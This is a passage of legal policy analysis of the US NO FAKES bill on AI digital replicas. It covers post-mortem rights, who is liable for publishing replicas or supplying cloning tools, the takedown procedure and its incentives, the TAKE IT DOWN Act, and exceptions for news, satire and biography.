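| Rules | Can the studio rely on the clause? | What would make it valid? |
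|---|---|---|
| NO FAKES bill | No, because it doesn't describe the uses | A specific description, for up to ten years |
| California | No, because all three conditions hold | A specific description, or a lawyer and clear terms |
| New York | Probably not | The same, or perhaps a clear clause that she signed separately |
| The 2023 union contract, if it applied | No, because her consent must be specific | A specific description, plus pay for the days replaced |
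| A state with no special law | Probably yes | It is probably valid already, unless a judge finds it grossly unfair |

Now suppose she had a lawyer who negotiated a higher fee and set out the terms clearly but left the wording about uses unchanged. The clause becomes enforceable in California and New York but remains invalid under the bill. The bill's approach is better here because, although a lawyer can get her more money for unlimited permission, neither of them can know what the studio will want her replica to do in fifteen years.

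If the contract instead allowed the studio to use her replica "as the same character in the next two seasons", it would probably be valid under both state laws and the bill, even if she had no lawyer. She would know what she was agreeing to, but she might still have had no real choice. No rule about contract wording can fix that, which is why the union's pay terms matter.

### After death

The bill's ban on selling the right ends when a person dies. Her heirs can sell it outright, so a company could own the right to a dead singer's voice. The heirs can also grant licences that last longer than ten years.

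The right lasts for ten years after death. The owner can then renew it for five years at a time, up to a total of seventy years. For each renewal, the owner must file a notice with the Copyright Office, swearing that the person's voice or likeness has been in authorised public use within the last two years.

Rothman objected that this rewards families who commercialise their dead and gives only ten years to those who would rather not. The June version weakens her objection for performers, because it counts the commercial availability of an old recording or film as use. The actor Robin Williams, who died in 2014, restricted the use of his likeness for 25 years after his death. Under the June version his heirs could respect that wish and still renew, since his films are on sale. Because he died more than ten years ago, they would have to register within 90 days of the law taking effect. A schoolteacher's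 family would normally have nothing on sale, so they could not renew unless they started using her voice or face in public.

The seventy-year limit would exclude some famous people. Curren's *Digital Replicas* introduces the problem of replicas with film-makers' 2019 announcement that they had cast James Dean, who died in 1955, in a new film. Dean's seventy years ended in September 2025, and Marilyn Monroe's would end in 2032.

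MultiState reports that state terms of protection after death run from 10 to 100 years, and that several states were considering longer ones in 2026. New York provides 40 years and California 70. The bill would leave in place state replica laws that existed on 2 January 2025, so a film-maker could be free to use a dead actor's replica under federal law and still be liable in California. New York's position is less certain because it rewrote its rules on replicas of dead performers in December 2025. Rothman had already warned that the bill doesn't make clear what happens if a state amends an older law after the January 2025 cutoff.

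California's AB 1836, in force since January 2025, extended the state's protection of dead celebrities' voices and likenesses from merchandise and advertising to replicas in films and sound recordings. Anyone who makes or distributes such a replica without consent owes the greater of $10,000 or actual damages, according to the Joint Policy Committee (2024), which negotiates with the actors' union on behalf of advertisers. The law still covers only a "deceased personality", a term that an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection uses interchangeably with "celebrity". A mother who finds a chatbot speaking in her dead son's voice would have no claim under the law unless his identity had commercial value.

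#### Whether the dead should have such a right

New York's legislators justified their 2025 amendment by saying that anyone with a smartphone can now make a replica, and that the state must protect the dead "from being exploited" (quoted by the law firm Golenbock). They explained why replicas of the dead are now common, but not whom the replicas harm. A dead singer can't suffer humiliation or lose work. Opponents of any right after death could add that the dead belong partly to history, and that heirs may use a veto to suppress an unflattering portrayal. The bill's exception for biographical works reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

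Two other arguments for a right after death are better. Living people care about what others will do with their voices after they die, just as they care about their wills, and many would be distressed if a company could make them endorse a casino soon after their death. Relatives can also suffer directly, like the mother with the chatbot. Both arguments apply to everyone, and both justify a right to refuse more readily than a right to sell. They also weaken with time. After seventy years, hardly anyone who knew the person is still alive, and the right may belong to a company that bought it from a grandchild.

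Lost income is a weaker reason for a new right. A performer's family already inherits her savings and any copyrights or royalties she owned, and few people would become actors only because a studio might pay their grandchildren for a replica.

Rothman points out that if the law treats the right as valuable property, it would count towards a dead person's taxable estate, and heirs might have to license a replica to pay the tax. In 2021 the US Tax Court valued Michael Jackson's name and likeness at his death at about $4 million, after the tax authority had argued for $161 million. The federal estate tax reaches only very rich families, but companies most want replicas of those families' relatives. Rothman would exclude the right from the tax. She and the legal scholar Anita Allen also argue that a right after death should follow the wishes of both the dead person and their relatives, and should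 last equally long for everyone.

New York's law is far from that idea. Its right is freely transferable, and the State Senate kept a provision that preserves contracts in which people assigned their rights while alive. A twenty-year-old dancer who needs the work could sign away the right for the forty years after her death. If she signs nothing, leaves no will and has no close relatives, the right ends when she dies, and nobody can object to a replica of her.

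The bill would let people leave the right to someone in a will, but most private citizens will never think to do so. A drafter could let close relatives refuse replicas for a fixed period after the death, perhaps twenty years, unless the person had agreed otherwise. The relatives would not have to register or sell anything, and the period would be the same for a schoolteacher's family as for a singer's.

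## Which acts are unlawful, and what the defendant must know

A right to refuse digital replicas is useful only against people whom the law makes liable. Suppose a comedian uses an online tool to clone a mayor's voice, makes a clip in which the mayor sings an apology for the city's potholes, and posts it on a video site. A law could make the comedian, the company that supplied the tool, or the company that runs the site liable, but they don't all know the same things. The comedian knows that the mayor never sang the song, while the site's operator may not know that the clip exists until somebody complains.

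### Making a replica in private

The version of the NO FAKES bill that the U.S. Senate printed in June forbids making an unauthorised replica available to the public, and supplying the public with certain tools for producing one. It does not forbid producing a replica, so the mayor would have no claim under it if the comedian had played the clip only to his wife.

There are good reasons for this limit. A film editor may want to try out a replica before asking the actor for permission, and researchers need fakes to test detection software. A ban on private replicas would also be hard to enforce without searching people's computers. But the limit lets some blameworthy people escape liability. If a pupil clones his teacher's voice and sends the file to one friend, who posts it, the teacher can sue the friend but perhaps not the pupil.

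It probably also excludes scam calls made with a cloned voice, because a fraudster who phones a woman in her grandson's voice is communicating with her, not with the public. Yet when the sponsors introduced the bill in May, Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), quoted her as saying that AI should not give "scammers and online predators a free pass". The bill would help a doctor whose cloned face is used to sell fake medicine in online advertisements, but the grandmother would have to rely on the ordinary law of fraud.

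### Publishing a replica

An ordinary publisher is liable only if he knows that the material is a digital replica and that its use is unauthorised, or deliberately avoids finding out. The comedian knows both facts. A taxi driver who shares the clip because he thinks the mayor really sang is not liable. He is still not liable if he later learns the truth and deletes the clip as soon as he can.

Deliberately avoiding the truth is more than carelessness. Suppose a colleague warns a radio producer that the man who sent her a clip is known for making fakes, and she tells the colleague not to check it because she wants to broadcast it that evening. A court would probably treat her as if she knew the clip was fake. If nobody had warned her and she never thought to check, she would not be liable.

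This condition protects the many people who can't tell a clone from a recording. But it also means that the more convincing a fake is, the harder it is to prove that anyone who shared it knew it was fake. If the mayor wrote to the taxi driver that she never sang the song, he might not believe her, and the bill doesn't specify whether he would then count as knowing. Treating every denial as conclusive would be dangerous, since politicians also deny genuine recordings. A court should treat her message as one piece of evidence about what the driver knew.

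The defendant must know the relevant facts, but he doesn't have to know that they make his act unlawful. The comedian may know that the mayor didn't consent but sincerely believe that his song is a lawful parody. If a judge disagrees, that belief won't protect him.

### Supplying the tool

The bill forbids a tool if any one of three things is true:

1. Its main purpose is to produce replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals" without authorisation.
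2. It has little commercial use apart from that.
3. The supplier promotes it for that purpose, or knows that a partner is doing so.

Congress used very similar tests in 1998 when it banned devices for breaking copy protection. The supplier is liable only if it also knows, or avoids knowing, that the tool fits the description. If none of the three tests applies to the tool, its supplier is not liable for replicas that users make and publish with it.

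#### A general voice cloner

The comedian's tool can clone anyone's voice from a few seconds of speech. Its supplier didn't design it to imitate the mayor or any other particular person, and it has many lawful uses, such as dubbing a lecturer into Spanish in his own voice. The supplier therefore isn't liable unless it advertises the tool with a slogan like "Make your mayor say anything". The bill doesn't require the supplier to check that speakers have consented, although OpenAI recommended such checks in 2024.

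The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, fears that the clause covers much more. It argues that if a tool animates photographs, anyone in one of the photographs could file a notice and get the tool shut down. This is very probably a misreading, because the maker of such a tool hasn't specifically identified anyone. Cato could reply that each user identifies a person by uploading a picture. But then almost every cloning tool would be a tool for imitating "specifically identified" people, and the phrase would exclude almost nothing. The drafters could settle the question by adding the words "by the supplier". Until they do, an app store that receives a notice may drop the tool rather than find out which reading a court will adopt.

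The narrower reading also has a drawback, because it excludes general tools, which can do harm on an enormous scale. A committee analysis of a California Senate bill, the *Digital Dignity Act* (2026), cites a *New York Times* estimate that Grok, xAI's chatbot, posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Grok has many other uses and is not built around particular people, so the tool clause would not apply to it. The women would have to argue that xAI published the images and prove that the company knew about them.

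Minnesota has gone further and banned "nudification" technology outright. xAI is challenging the ban in court, and Masnick (2026), a technology journalist with no sympathy for the company, calls the ban "ridiculously overbroad". The Californian bill, as it stood in April, took a more promising approach. It would have made suppliers of generative tools keep, for at least 90 days, records that could help a court trace a replica's origin. That would help victims find the person responsible without banning tools that most people use lawfully.

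#### A model file trained on one singer

Suppose a fan trains a small model on a singer's records and uploads it to a file-sharing site under her name. Anyone who downloads it can make it sing anything in her voice. This is the clearest case for the tool clause, and the fan would owe her at least $5,000 even if nobody used the file. If he had called it "Country Female 3", she could still argue that he designed it to imitate her, because he trained it on nobody else. A website whose main function is distributing such files loses the protections the bill gives platforms.

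#### An assistant with a built-in voice

The tool clause hardly fits a product like ChatGPT with the Sky voice, since people use it mainly to get answers. Johansson would do better to argue that OpenAI published a replica of her every time Sky spoke. OpenAI would reply that it believed the voice belonged to the actress it had hired, and so didn't know of any unauthorised replica. It could add that the bill protects suppliers of lawful tools, though the drafters presumably had in mind replicas that users make, not a voice the company chose.

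If a court treated OpenAI as an ordinary publisher, the company could also escape liability by withdrawing the voice promptly once it learned of the problem, as it arguably did with Sky. So Johansson might have received no money even if the bill had been law in May 2024.

### One complaint from notice to restoration

A platform doesn't have to look for replicas. It becomes liable for a user's upload only after it receives a valid notice or a court order, or deliberately avoids receiving one. Sites that mainly show users' uploads are covered automatically, while search engines, app stores and cloud storage companies can join the scheme by registering someone to receive complaints. The bill excuses app stores and private cloud services outside the scheme if they remove a replica promptly once they know about it, although NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, objects that the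 bill doesn't address them. The bill doesn't specify what sort of complaint gives them that knowledge.

If the mayor objected to the potholes song, her complaint would go through five stages:

1. The mayor sends the site a signed notice that identifies her and the clip. She states that she believes in good faith that the clip is an unauthorised replica and that none of the exceptions for news, satire and so on applies. An electronic signature is enough.
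2. The site removes the clip "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible", and tells both her and the comedian. It doesn't have to ask for his side first.
3. The site makes a digital fingerprint of the clip and removes matching copies that people upload after it has processed the notice. For copies that were already online, she has to send the addresses.
4. The comedian can send a counter-notice explaining why the clip is lawful. He has to sign it by hand in front of a notary, swear to it under penalty of perjury, give his address and telephone number, and agree that the mayor can sue him in federal court.
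5. The site may then restore the clip, but it doesn't have to. If it chooses to, it must send the mayor a copy of the counter-notice and wait at least 14 days. If she sues, the clip has to stay down.

The wait before restoration is at least 14 days, although CMS's *The War on Digital Replicas* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes restoration as happening within 14 days. If the mayor complains ten days before an election, voters won't see the song again until after the election.

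The third stage depends heavily on the kind of fingerprint. A cryptographic hash function turns a file into a short string of characters. Identical files always give the same string, but trimming half a second from a clip gives a different one. A site that uses this method will almost never remove the wrong clip, but anyone can evade it in a minute. More elaborate fingerprints survive trimming and compression because they record how a clip sounds or looks. They also match the same clip inside a critic's review, where its use may be lawful, and even a perfect match doesn't show why somebody posted the clip. The bill lets the site choose its method, but the method must be "effectively certain" not to confuse different pieces of material.

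The fourth stage demands much more of the comedian than the first does of the mayor. The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult industry, points out in *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)* that copyright law accepts an electronic signature on a counter-notice. An anonymous satirist would have to give up his anonymity to defend a joke. Even if he doesn't respond, he might lose his anonymity, because the mayor can file her notice and a sworn declaration with a court clerk and get a subpoena for his identity, without persuading a judge that her complaint has merit.

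### Why a platform removes doubtful clips

The bill sets minimum payments, and anyone who can prove a larger loss can claim that instead.

| Who pays | What they did | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| An individual | Knowingly published a replica | $5,000 per work |
| A company that isn't an online service | Knowingly published a replica | $25,000 per work |
| A platform that tried in good faith to follow the complaints procedure | Violated the right after a valid notice | $25,000 per work |
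| A platform that did not | Violated the right after a valid notice | $5,000 for each copy or showing, up to $750,000 per work |
| A supplier | Knowingly supplied a forbidden tool | $5,000 per tool for an individual, usually $25,000 for a company |
| Anyone using the complaints procedure | Sent a notice or counter-notice that they knew was false or had not considered in good faith | $25,000 per notice |

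If every view counts as a showing, a clip reaches the $750,000 limit after 150 views. A winning claimant also recovers her lawyers' fees, but a winning defendant recovers his only if the claimant sued in bad faith.

Suppose the site has received the mayor's notice and is deciding whether to leave the clip up. Let *b* be what the clip earns the site, *p* the chance that a court would find it unlawful, *s* the chance that she would sue, and *D* the damages. Leaving the clip up makes financial sense only if

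*b* > *p* × *s* × *D*

Say the clip earns $2, and one complainant in 50 would sue. With damages of $25,000, the right side is $500 × *p*, so the site should leave the clip up only if *p* is below 0.4%, which means being more than 99.6% sure that the song is lawful. With damages of $750,000, *p* would have to be below one in 7,500. These figures are invented, but the site does earn almost nothing from any one clip, and the comedian is unlikely to sue it for removing his.

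Under the bill, a registered platform that reasonably but mistakenly believes a clip isn't a digital replica, perhaps because it sounds like a human impressionist, owes only the victim's actual loss. The bill gives no such protection to a platform that reasonably believes a replica is satire or news. In June the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, the American Civil Liberties Union and others objected to this omission in a letter to the Senate. They warned of a "heckler's veto", in which people silence speech they dislike by complaining about it.

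EFF adds that a platform that guesses wrong could owe up to $750,000 per work, but the bill is unclear about this. A site that refuses to remove the song because it honestly considers the song satire could argue that it followed the procedure in good faith and owes only $25,000. The mayor's lawyers would reply that the procedure requires removal, and a cautious site will assume they are right. NetChoice likewise says the gap between the two amounts gives platforms a "dangerous financial incentive" to remove too much.

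The pressure on the platform is weaker once the comedian has sent his counter-notice, because the platform keeps its protection from liability if it waits the 14 days and then restores the clip. How much this helps depends largely on how many people would find a notary and give a mayor their home address to get a 40-second clip restored.

### What copyright complaints show

Copyright law has had a similar procedure since 1998. The best comparison is YouTube's public web form for copyright removal requests, because anyone can use it, just as anyone could send a notice under the bill. According to YouTube figures quoted on chat.macaw.me, its reviewers thought more than 6% of the requests made through the form in 2025 likely involved a false claim of copyright ownership. The rate of attempted abuse was over ten times higher than for YouTube's other removal tools, most of which only selected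 copyright owners can use. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals* gives worse figures from 2021, with 8.6% of web form claims classed as abusive and another 6.5% as invalid.

YouTube also has an automatic system, Content ID, which compares uploads with material supplied by large copyright owners. Google's *Transparency Report* records that users disputed fewer than 1% of Content ID claims in the second half of 2023, and that more than 65% of those disputes succeeded. Supporters of takedown procedures can emphasise the low dispute rate and opponents the high success rate, but neither figure measures how many claims were wrong. The undisputed claims were probably more accurate, because people with a good case are more likely to dispute a claim, but some uploaders who didn't dispute must have given up or never understood that they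 could object.

If an uploader persists through every stage of a dispute, YouTube restores the video and the copyright owner has to sue to get it removed again. Uploaders got that far with 10,698 claims in 2025, and fewer than 1% of those claims led to a lawsuit. Some owners may have had good claims that weren't worth the cost of a lawyer. Still, the low rate of lawsuits suggests that if uploaders persisted long enough to have their clips restored under the NO FAKES procedure, most of those clips would stay up.

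Complaints about voices could go wrong more often than copyright complaints. A copyright owner can usually compare two files, but the video site would have to judge whether the voice is readily identifiable as the mayor's, whether she agreed, and whether a song about potholes is satire.

Automating notices may make matters worse. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"* reports that Google's search engine received more than five billion copyright removal requests in 2025, many for pages it had never listed. The bill improves on copyright law by treating anyone who sends a notice without considering in good faith whether an exception applies as having knowingly lied. The sender then owes at least $25,000, so a record label would take a serious risk by letting software send thousands of notices that no person had considered.

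The penalty would do less to deter the mayor. She only has to consider the exceptions sincerely, even if she gets them wrong, and many politicians sincerely believe that jokes about them are unfair. The comedian would also have to sue her to collect the money. His lawyer could easily cost more than $25,000, and he might not be able to recover the fees, because the bill awards them to the "recipient" of a false notice, which may mean the site rather than him.

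### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person, real or AI-made, without their consent. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)* lists what a request must contain: a signature, enough information to find the image, a brief good-faith statement that the person did not consent to its publication, and contact details. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, can sue a platform that ignores requests, but the victim doesn't receive damages from the platform.

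The commission's early work has focused on platforms that may remove too little. By 20 May it had sent warning letters to a dozen websites, according to Newsroom America. In September the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) told victims how to complain about a missed deadline. Much less information is available about lawful pictures that platforms have removed by mistake. The act has no counter-notice procedure, so an uploader whose picture is removed has no formal way to object, and platforms have no count of objections to publish.

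The 48-hour limit is easier to defend for intimate images than it would be for replicas in general. A platform can usually see whether a picture is sexual, few such pictures contribute to public debate, and a day's delay can do the victim lasting damage. A senator can consistently support rapid removal of sexual images and oppose it for political jokes. Ted Cruz, who blocked the NO FAKES bill in September, introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act with Amy Klobuchar, a sponsor of both. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz's Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake 'Revenge Porn'* records an earlier attempt to pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which another senator blocked.

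However, Cruz chose a poor example of a political joke. He praised the AI campaign videos of Spencer Pratt, a former reality television star who ran for mayor of Los Angeles, as speech that a bill like this should not cover. According to CMS, the videos portrayed Pratt as Batman and Luke Skywalker. The bill would not stop Pratt from publishing replicas of himself, because he needs no one else's permission to do that. If he had also cloned his opponents, their permission would matter.

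### The sponsors' reply and the cost to small sites

The sponsors say they have already addressed many of these objections. Chris Coons called the bill a "real compromise" in Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), which notes the bill's exemptions and its new procedure for contesting removals. Some critics have also overstated what the bill covers. It doesn't protect style, although EFF's *Tell Congress* (2026) calls it a property right in someone's "look, voice, and general style".

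The sponsors also have support from platforms. TikTok has praised the bill, and RIAA, the record companies' trade association, lists Google, YouTube and Spotify as supporters of the bill. This is good evidence that large companies can comply with it, but a site run by a few people doesn't have YouTube's filters or legal department.

CCIA's *The Real Costs of the NO FAKES Act* (2025), from another technology trade association, tried to estimate what a small site would pay. It imagined a start-up with $8.7 million in capital, ten million files and a million new uploads a month. The first year would cost $1.64 million:

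- $500,000 to fingerprint the existing files
- $600,000 to fingerprint new ones
- $540,000 to handle 5,000 notices a month, at $9 each

CCIA's estimate was for the 2025 version and looks much too high for the current one. Platforms now have to match only files uploaded after a notice, so they have no obvious need to fingerprint old ones. A site that chose simple hashes would pay far less than CCIA's five cents a file. The third figure assumes that one upload in 200 leads to a notice. At one in 10,000, the site would handle 100 notices a month and spend about $10,800 a year. But part of a small site's savings would come from using fingerprints that anyone can evade and from not checking whether notices are justified. Reading a notice carefully costs $9 for fifteen minutes of an employee's time, which is more than most clips will ever earn.

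The Californian bill offered a better model for doubtful cases. It would have given a large platform 48 hours to review a report and either remove the replica or explain in writing why it had not. A public prosecutor could have sued a platform that systematically failed to handle valid reports in good faith, but the platform would not have owed a fixed sum for each honest mistake. Small changes to the NO FAKES bill could achieve much of this. Its drafters could extend the protection for reasonable beliefs to cover satire and news, and require platforms to restore a clip after a valid counter-notice unless the complainant sues. They could also let the comedian sign electronically, as the mayor can. The site could then leave the potholes song online without risking $750,000 if a judge decided it was not satire. It would still have to remove a clip in which the mayor's cloned voice gave voters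 the wrong election date.

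## Exceptions for news, art, parody and criticism

A law based on consent alone would let a mayor remove a parody song in which a clone of her voice apologises for potholes, because she never agreed to it. Public figures would approve flattering imitations and refuse the others, so voters would see only the portrayals that politicians liked. The law would also hinder journalists, who often have to play a fake recording to explain that it is fake.

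American courts have long protected ridicule of public figures. In 1983 *Hustler* magazine printed a mock advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell recalled having sex with his mother in an outhouse. A jury found that nobody could reasonably take the advertisement as a description of real events, but awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award in 1988, holding that a public figure can't recover damages for such a parody unless it contains a false statement of fact that the publisher made knowingly or recklessly.

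When comedians clone a voice, judges can't be as sure that listeners will know they are joking. The comedian's followers will recognise the potholes song as a joke, but someone who receives only the audio from a friend may not.

### The human cannonball

The Supreme Court has decided only one right of publicity case, *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting*, in 1977. Hugo Zacchini performed at an Ohio county fair, flying from a cannon into a net about 200 feet away. He asked a freelance reporter not to film him, but the reporter came back the next day and filmed the whole act, which lasted about 15 seconds. A local television station showed it on the evening news with favourable comments. Zacchini sued for $25,000. Ohio's highest court ruled for the station because it had reported a matter of public interest, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling by five votes to four.

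Justice White wrote for the majority that the Constitution does not protect a broadcaster who shows a performer's entire act without his consent. He compared Zacchini's right to copyright and reasoned that people who could watch the act at home would be less willing to pay to see it at the fair. He added that the case would have been very different if the station had merely described the act, even with a picture of Zacchini. The decision allowed Ohio to give Zacchini a claim but did not require it to. Justice Powell, dissenting, feared that broadcasters who were unsure what counted as an entire act would stop showing film of such events.

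Supporters of the NO FAKES bill rely heavily on this ruling. In *The NO FAKES Act is urgent, carefully crafted and constitutionally sound*, for example, Bennett (2026), general counsel of the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, describes it as a decision about "performance replacement". That stretches the facts, because the station showed genuine film of Zacchini, not an imitation. White's economic argument does apply to a fake concert that fans watch instead of paying to see the singer, but not to the potholes song, because the mayor has no singing career that the song could harm.

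### Four tests for one film scene

The Supreme Court has not ruled again on when free speech defeats a right of publicity claim, and lower courts have developed several incompatible tests for deciding the question.

Suppose a director makes a two-hour satire about pop stars who give private concerts for dictators. In one three-minute scene, a photorealistic replica of a real, living singer performs a new song in her cloned voice at a dictator's birthday party. The director never asked her permission. The film uses her real name but is obviously fiction.

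California's Supreme Court created the **transformative use** test in *Comedy III v. Saderup* in 2001. The company that owned the rights to the Three Stooges had sued an artist for selling prints and T-shirts of his charcoal drawing of them. The court asked whether the likeness was one of the raw materials of an original work or its "very sum and substance". The artist lost because his drawing was skilful but literal. The court thought Andy Warhol's celebrity portraits might have passed because he used them to comment on fame.

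The result for the film depends on whether the judge considers the whole film or only the replica. The film as a whole makes the singer one part of a story about dictators. But in 2011 a Californian appeals court ruled against the maker of a video game with realistic avatars of the band No Doubt, largely because the avatars played music, as the band was famous for doing. The replica in the film does the same. A judge who took that approach would treat the director better if he had distorted the singer's appearance. DC Comics won a case in 2003 after turning two musicians into half-worm villains. It is odd for a law to protect satire less when it is more lifelike, though a lifelike replica is also more likely to replace a performer.

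Missouri's Supreme Court preferred a **predominant purpose** test, which asks whether a product mainly exploits the commercial value of someone's identity or mainly makes an expressive comment. In 2003 it ruled for the hockey player Tony Twist, whose name the creator of the comic *Spawn* had given to a gangster. Under this test the director would probably win, because the singer appears in only three minutes of the film, but he might lose if he put her face on every poster. The test is hard to apply to commercial art because most film-makers want both to say something and to sell tickets.

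**Relatedness.** In 1989 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by the dancer Ginger Rogers over *Ginger and Fred*, a Federico Fellini film about two Italian performers who had imitated her and Fred Astaire. Under the court's test, a creator may use a celebrity's name unless it is wholly unrelated to the work or the work is a disguised advertisement. In the example of the director and the singer, the director wins easily because his film is about singers like her. But he might also win if he replaced the whole film with a two-hour fake concert and a short joke about dictators. Judges designed the test for names in titles, and it gives a performer little protection from being replaced by a replica.

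A federal appeals court used **case-by-case balancing** in 1996 to protect parody baseball cards. It weighed the public's interest in the jokes against the players' losses, which it thought were small, partly because players rarely license mockery of themselves. The director would probably win under this method too, but he couldn't be certain when he filmed the scene.

The details of a balancing test can change the result. The NO AI FRAUD Act, a 2024 federal bill, would have required judges to consider whether the use was commercial, whether it competed with the person's own work, and whether the person was "necessary for and relevant to" the work's main expressive purpose. Bigman, in *Publicity Rights Are Expanding in the Shadow of the First Amendment*, objects that the last factor would make judges act as art critics. If a film depicted a real singer, for example, a strict judge might find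 the singer unnecessary because the director could have invented one.

The tests diverge further if the director also releases the song as a single.

| Test | The scene in the film | The song as a single |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative use | Depends on whether the judge considers the film or only the replica | Director probably loses |
| Predominant purpose | Director probably wins | Director probably loses |
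| Relatedness | Director wins | Director may still win, because the song is about singers like her |
| Balancing | Director probably wins | Director probably loses |
| Balancing under the NO AI FRAUD Act | Director may lose | Director very probably loses |

A better question for performers, and one closer to *Zacchini*, is whether people would watch or buy the replica instead of the singer's own work. Few fans would skip her concert because they had seen three minutes of satire, but some might play the single instead of her records. A private citizen has no audience to lose, so this question would not help her. She would usually complain that the replica deceived people or degraded her, and a law would have to address those harms separately.

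### The exclusions in the NO FAKES bill

The version of the NO FAKES bill that the U.S. Senate printed in June lists uses that do not violate the right, and it applies none of these tests.

#### News

The first exclusion covers "bona fide" news, public affairs and sports broadcasts or accounts, if the replica is the subject of the broadcast or account or is materially relevant to that subject. A television station can therefore play the potholes song in a report about the song. The word "account" suggests that a blogger can also qualify.

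A news programme could also use replicas of witnesses to re-enact a trial from which the judge had banned cameras. The replicas would be materially relevant, and the news exclusion, unlike the one for documentaries, has no condition about misleading viewers. A judge could hold that an unlabelled re-enactment wasn't "bona fide" news, but the drafters shouldn't have left such an important point to the interpretation of that phrase.

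#### Documentary and biography

A documentary, historical or biographical work may show a replica of a person as herself, with "some degree of fictionalization", unless the replica creates a false impression that the work is an authentic recording of her.

The 2021 film *Roadrunner*, about the late chef Anthony Bourdain, is a good test of that limit. Its director used AI to make Bourdain's voice read words he had written but never recorded, and the film did not tell viewers. Under the bill, Bourdain's heirs could argue that the audience took the passage for a real recording. The director could answer that the condition concerns "the work", which as a whole consisted largely of genuine footage. The heirs have the better argument, because otherwise a film-maker could hide any number of fake sentences among real ones. The drafters could prevent the dispute by making the condition refer to the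 passage instead of the work.

The rule is stricter for music. Suppose a studio clones a living singer's voice for the songs in a biographical film about her. The exclusion doesn't cover a replica in a musical recording that accompanies a film, "except to the extent" that the First Amendment protects it. Sheffner criticised much the same wording in Tennessee's ELVIS Act.

Ordinary fiction has no specific exclusion. If a studio uses a replica of a living footballer to portray him as himself in an invented thriller, it will have to argue that the thriller portrays him in a "biographical manner". If the replica plays a detective, the studio needs the footballer's consent. This is reasonable, because without the replica the studio would have had to hire him or another actor.

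#### Commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody

The bill protects these uses if they are "consistent with the public interest in bona fide" work of that kind. The words "bona fide" stop a fraudster from escaping liability by writing "parody" under a fake endorsement. The reference to the public interest is more troubling. It may only explain why satire deserves an exemption, or it may require each joke to serve the public interest, in which case a judge would have to decide whether a song about potholes does so. Bigman, who analysed the same wording in the 2025 version, treats it as a further restriction on speech. The drafters could delete the reference to the public interest without weakening the bill, because "bona fide" already excludes sham uses.

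The bill's exclusion is also generous in listing both parody and satire. In copyright cases, American judges protect parody, which mocks the work it borrows from, more readily than satire, which borrows from a work to mock something else. Under the bill, the director doesn't have to show that he was mocking the singer rather than the dictators.

The clause also has no condition about false impressions. That is sensible for satire, which often depends on a moment of confusion, but less so for commentary. A campaign group could publish a video in which a replica of a candidate reads aloud an embarrassing message he wrote ten years ago. The words are his and the video is a comment on him, but viewers may believe he recently said them on camera. A drafter could apply the false-impression condition to news and commentary but exempt satire and parody.

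#### Fleeting uses and advertisements

A use that is "fleeting or negligible" is lawful. This plainly covers a replica on a television in the background of a scene. Because of the word "or", it could also cover a four-second fake clip of a teacher confessing to theft, which is fleeting but hardly negligible. Replacing "or" with "and" would exclude such clips.

A studio may also use a replica to advertise a work that another exclusion covers, if the replica is relevant to that work. The director could put the birthday party scene in his trailer, but he couldn't license it to a party supply company.

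#### Rules and standards in the list

Most of the important words in these exclusions are standards rather than rules.

| Exclusion | Fairly definite words | Words left to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| News and sport | The replica is the subject of the report | "Bona fide", "materially relevant" |
| Documentary and biography | The person appears as herself; special treatment of music in films | "Some degree of fictionalization", "false impression", what the First Amendment protects |
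| Commentary, satire and so on | None beyond the names of the genres | "Bona fide", "consistent with the public interest" |
| Minor uses | None | "Fleeting or negligible" |
| Advertising | The advertised work must fall under another exclusion | "Relevant" |

The bill has clearer rules for institutions, exempting accredited non-profit schools and universities that aren't seeking a commercial advantage, as well as qualifying libraries and archives. A lecturer at an exempt university can post an AI replica of a politician for her students without considering whether her class counts as scholarship, but an independent teacher who charges for the same class has to consider it. The exclusions for news, art and comment don't apply to sexually explicit replicas, which the bill defines using an existing criminal statute.

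The exclusion for satire is therefore one of the vaguest, though few satirists can afford a lawyer to interpret it. Drafters could make it clearer by specifying whose opinion counts. For example, they could protect any replica in a work that a reasonable person would recognise as comedy after seeing all of it. This would still be a standard rather than a fixed rule, but comedians could apply it themselves by showing the work to a few strangers.

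### Overbreadth, vagueness and the defenders' answer

A law is overbroad if it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech compared with what it may legitimately forbid. An American court can strike down an entire overbroad law, even if the government could have punished the challenger's own speech. A law is vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. The NO FAKES bill could be challenged as overbroad because it covers almost every realistic replica that reaches the public and then exempts some uses, so any use the drafters forgot to exempt remains unlawful. It could also be challenged as vague because it uses words like "bona fide".

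Three senators raised First Amendment concerns at the committee meeting in June, according to Cogent Strategies. Of the three, Ted Cruz later gave the clearest example of speech at risk, which was satire from *The Onion*. This is weak evidence of overbreadth, since the exclusion for satire very probably covers *The Onion*, but it is better evidence of vagueness. *The Onion* told the Supreme Court in a 2022 brief that parody works by first passing for the real thing, and a reader who has just been fooled may not think the joke was bona fide.

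Bennett answers that the drafters listed the protected uses to prevent uncertainty about them. He points out that the bill punishes using a replica, not creating one, covers only realistic replicas of identifiable people, and doesn't favour any viewpoint. He argues that copyright and trademark law also restrict expression, and that courts have upheld both. He concedes that the exemptions are "a hard swallow" for performers, who will have to put up with some unpleasant but lawful uses.

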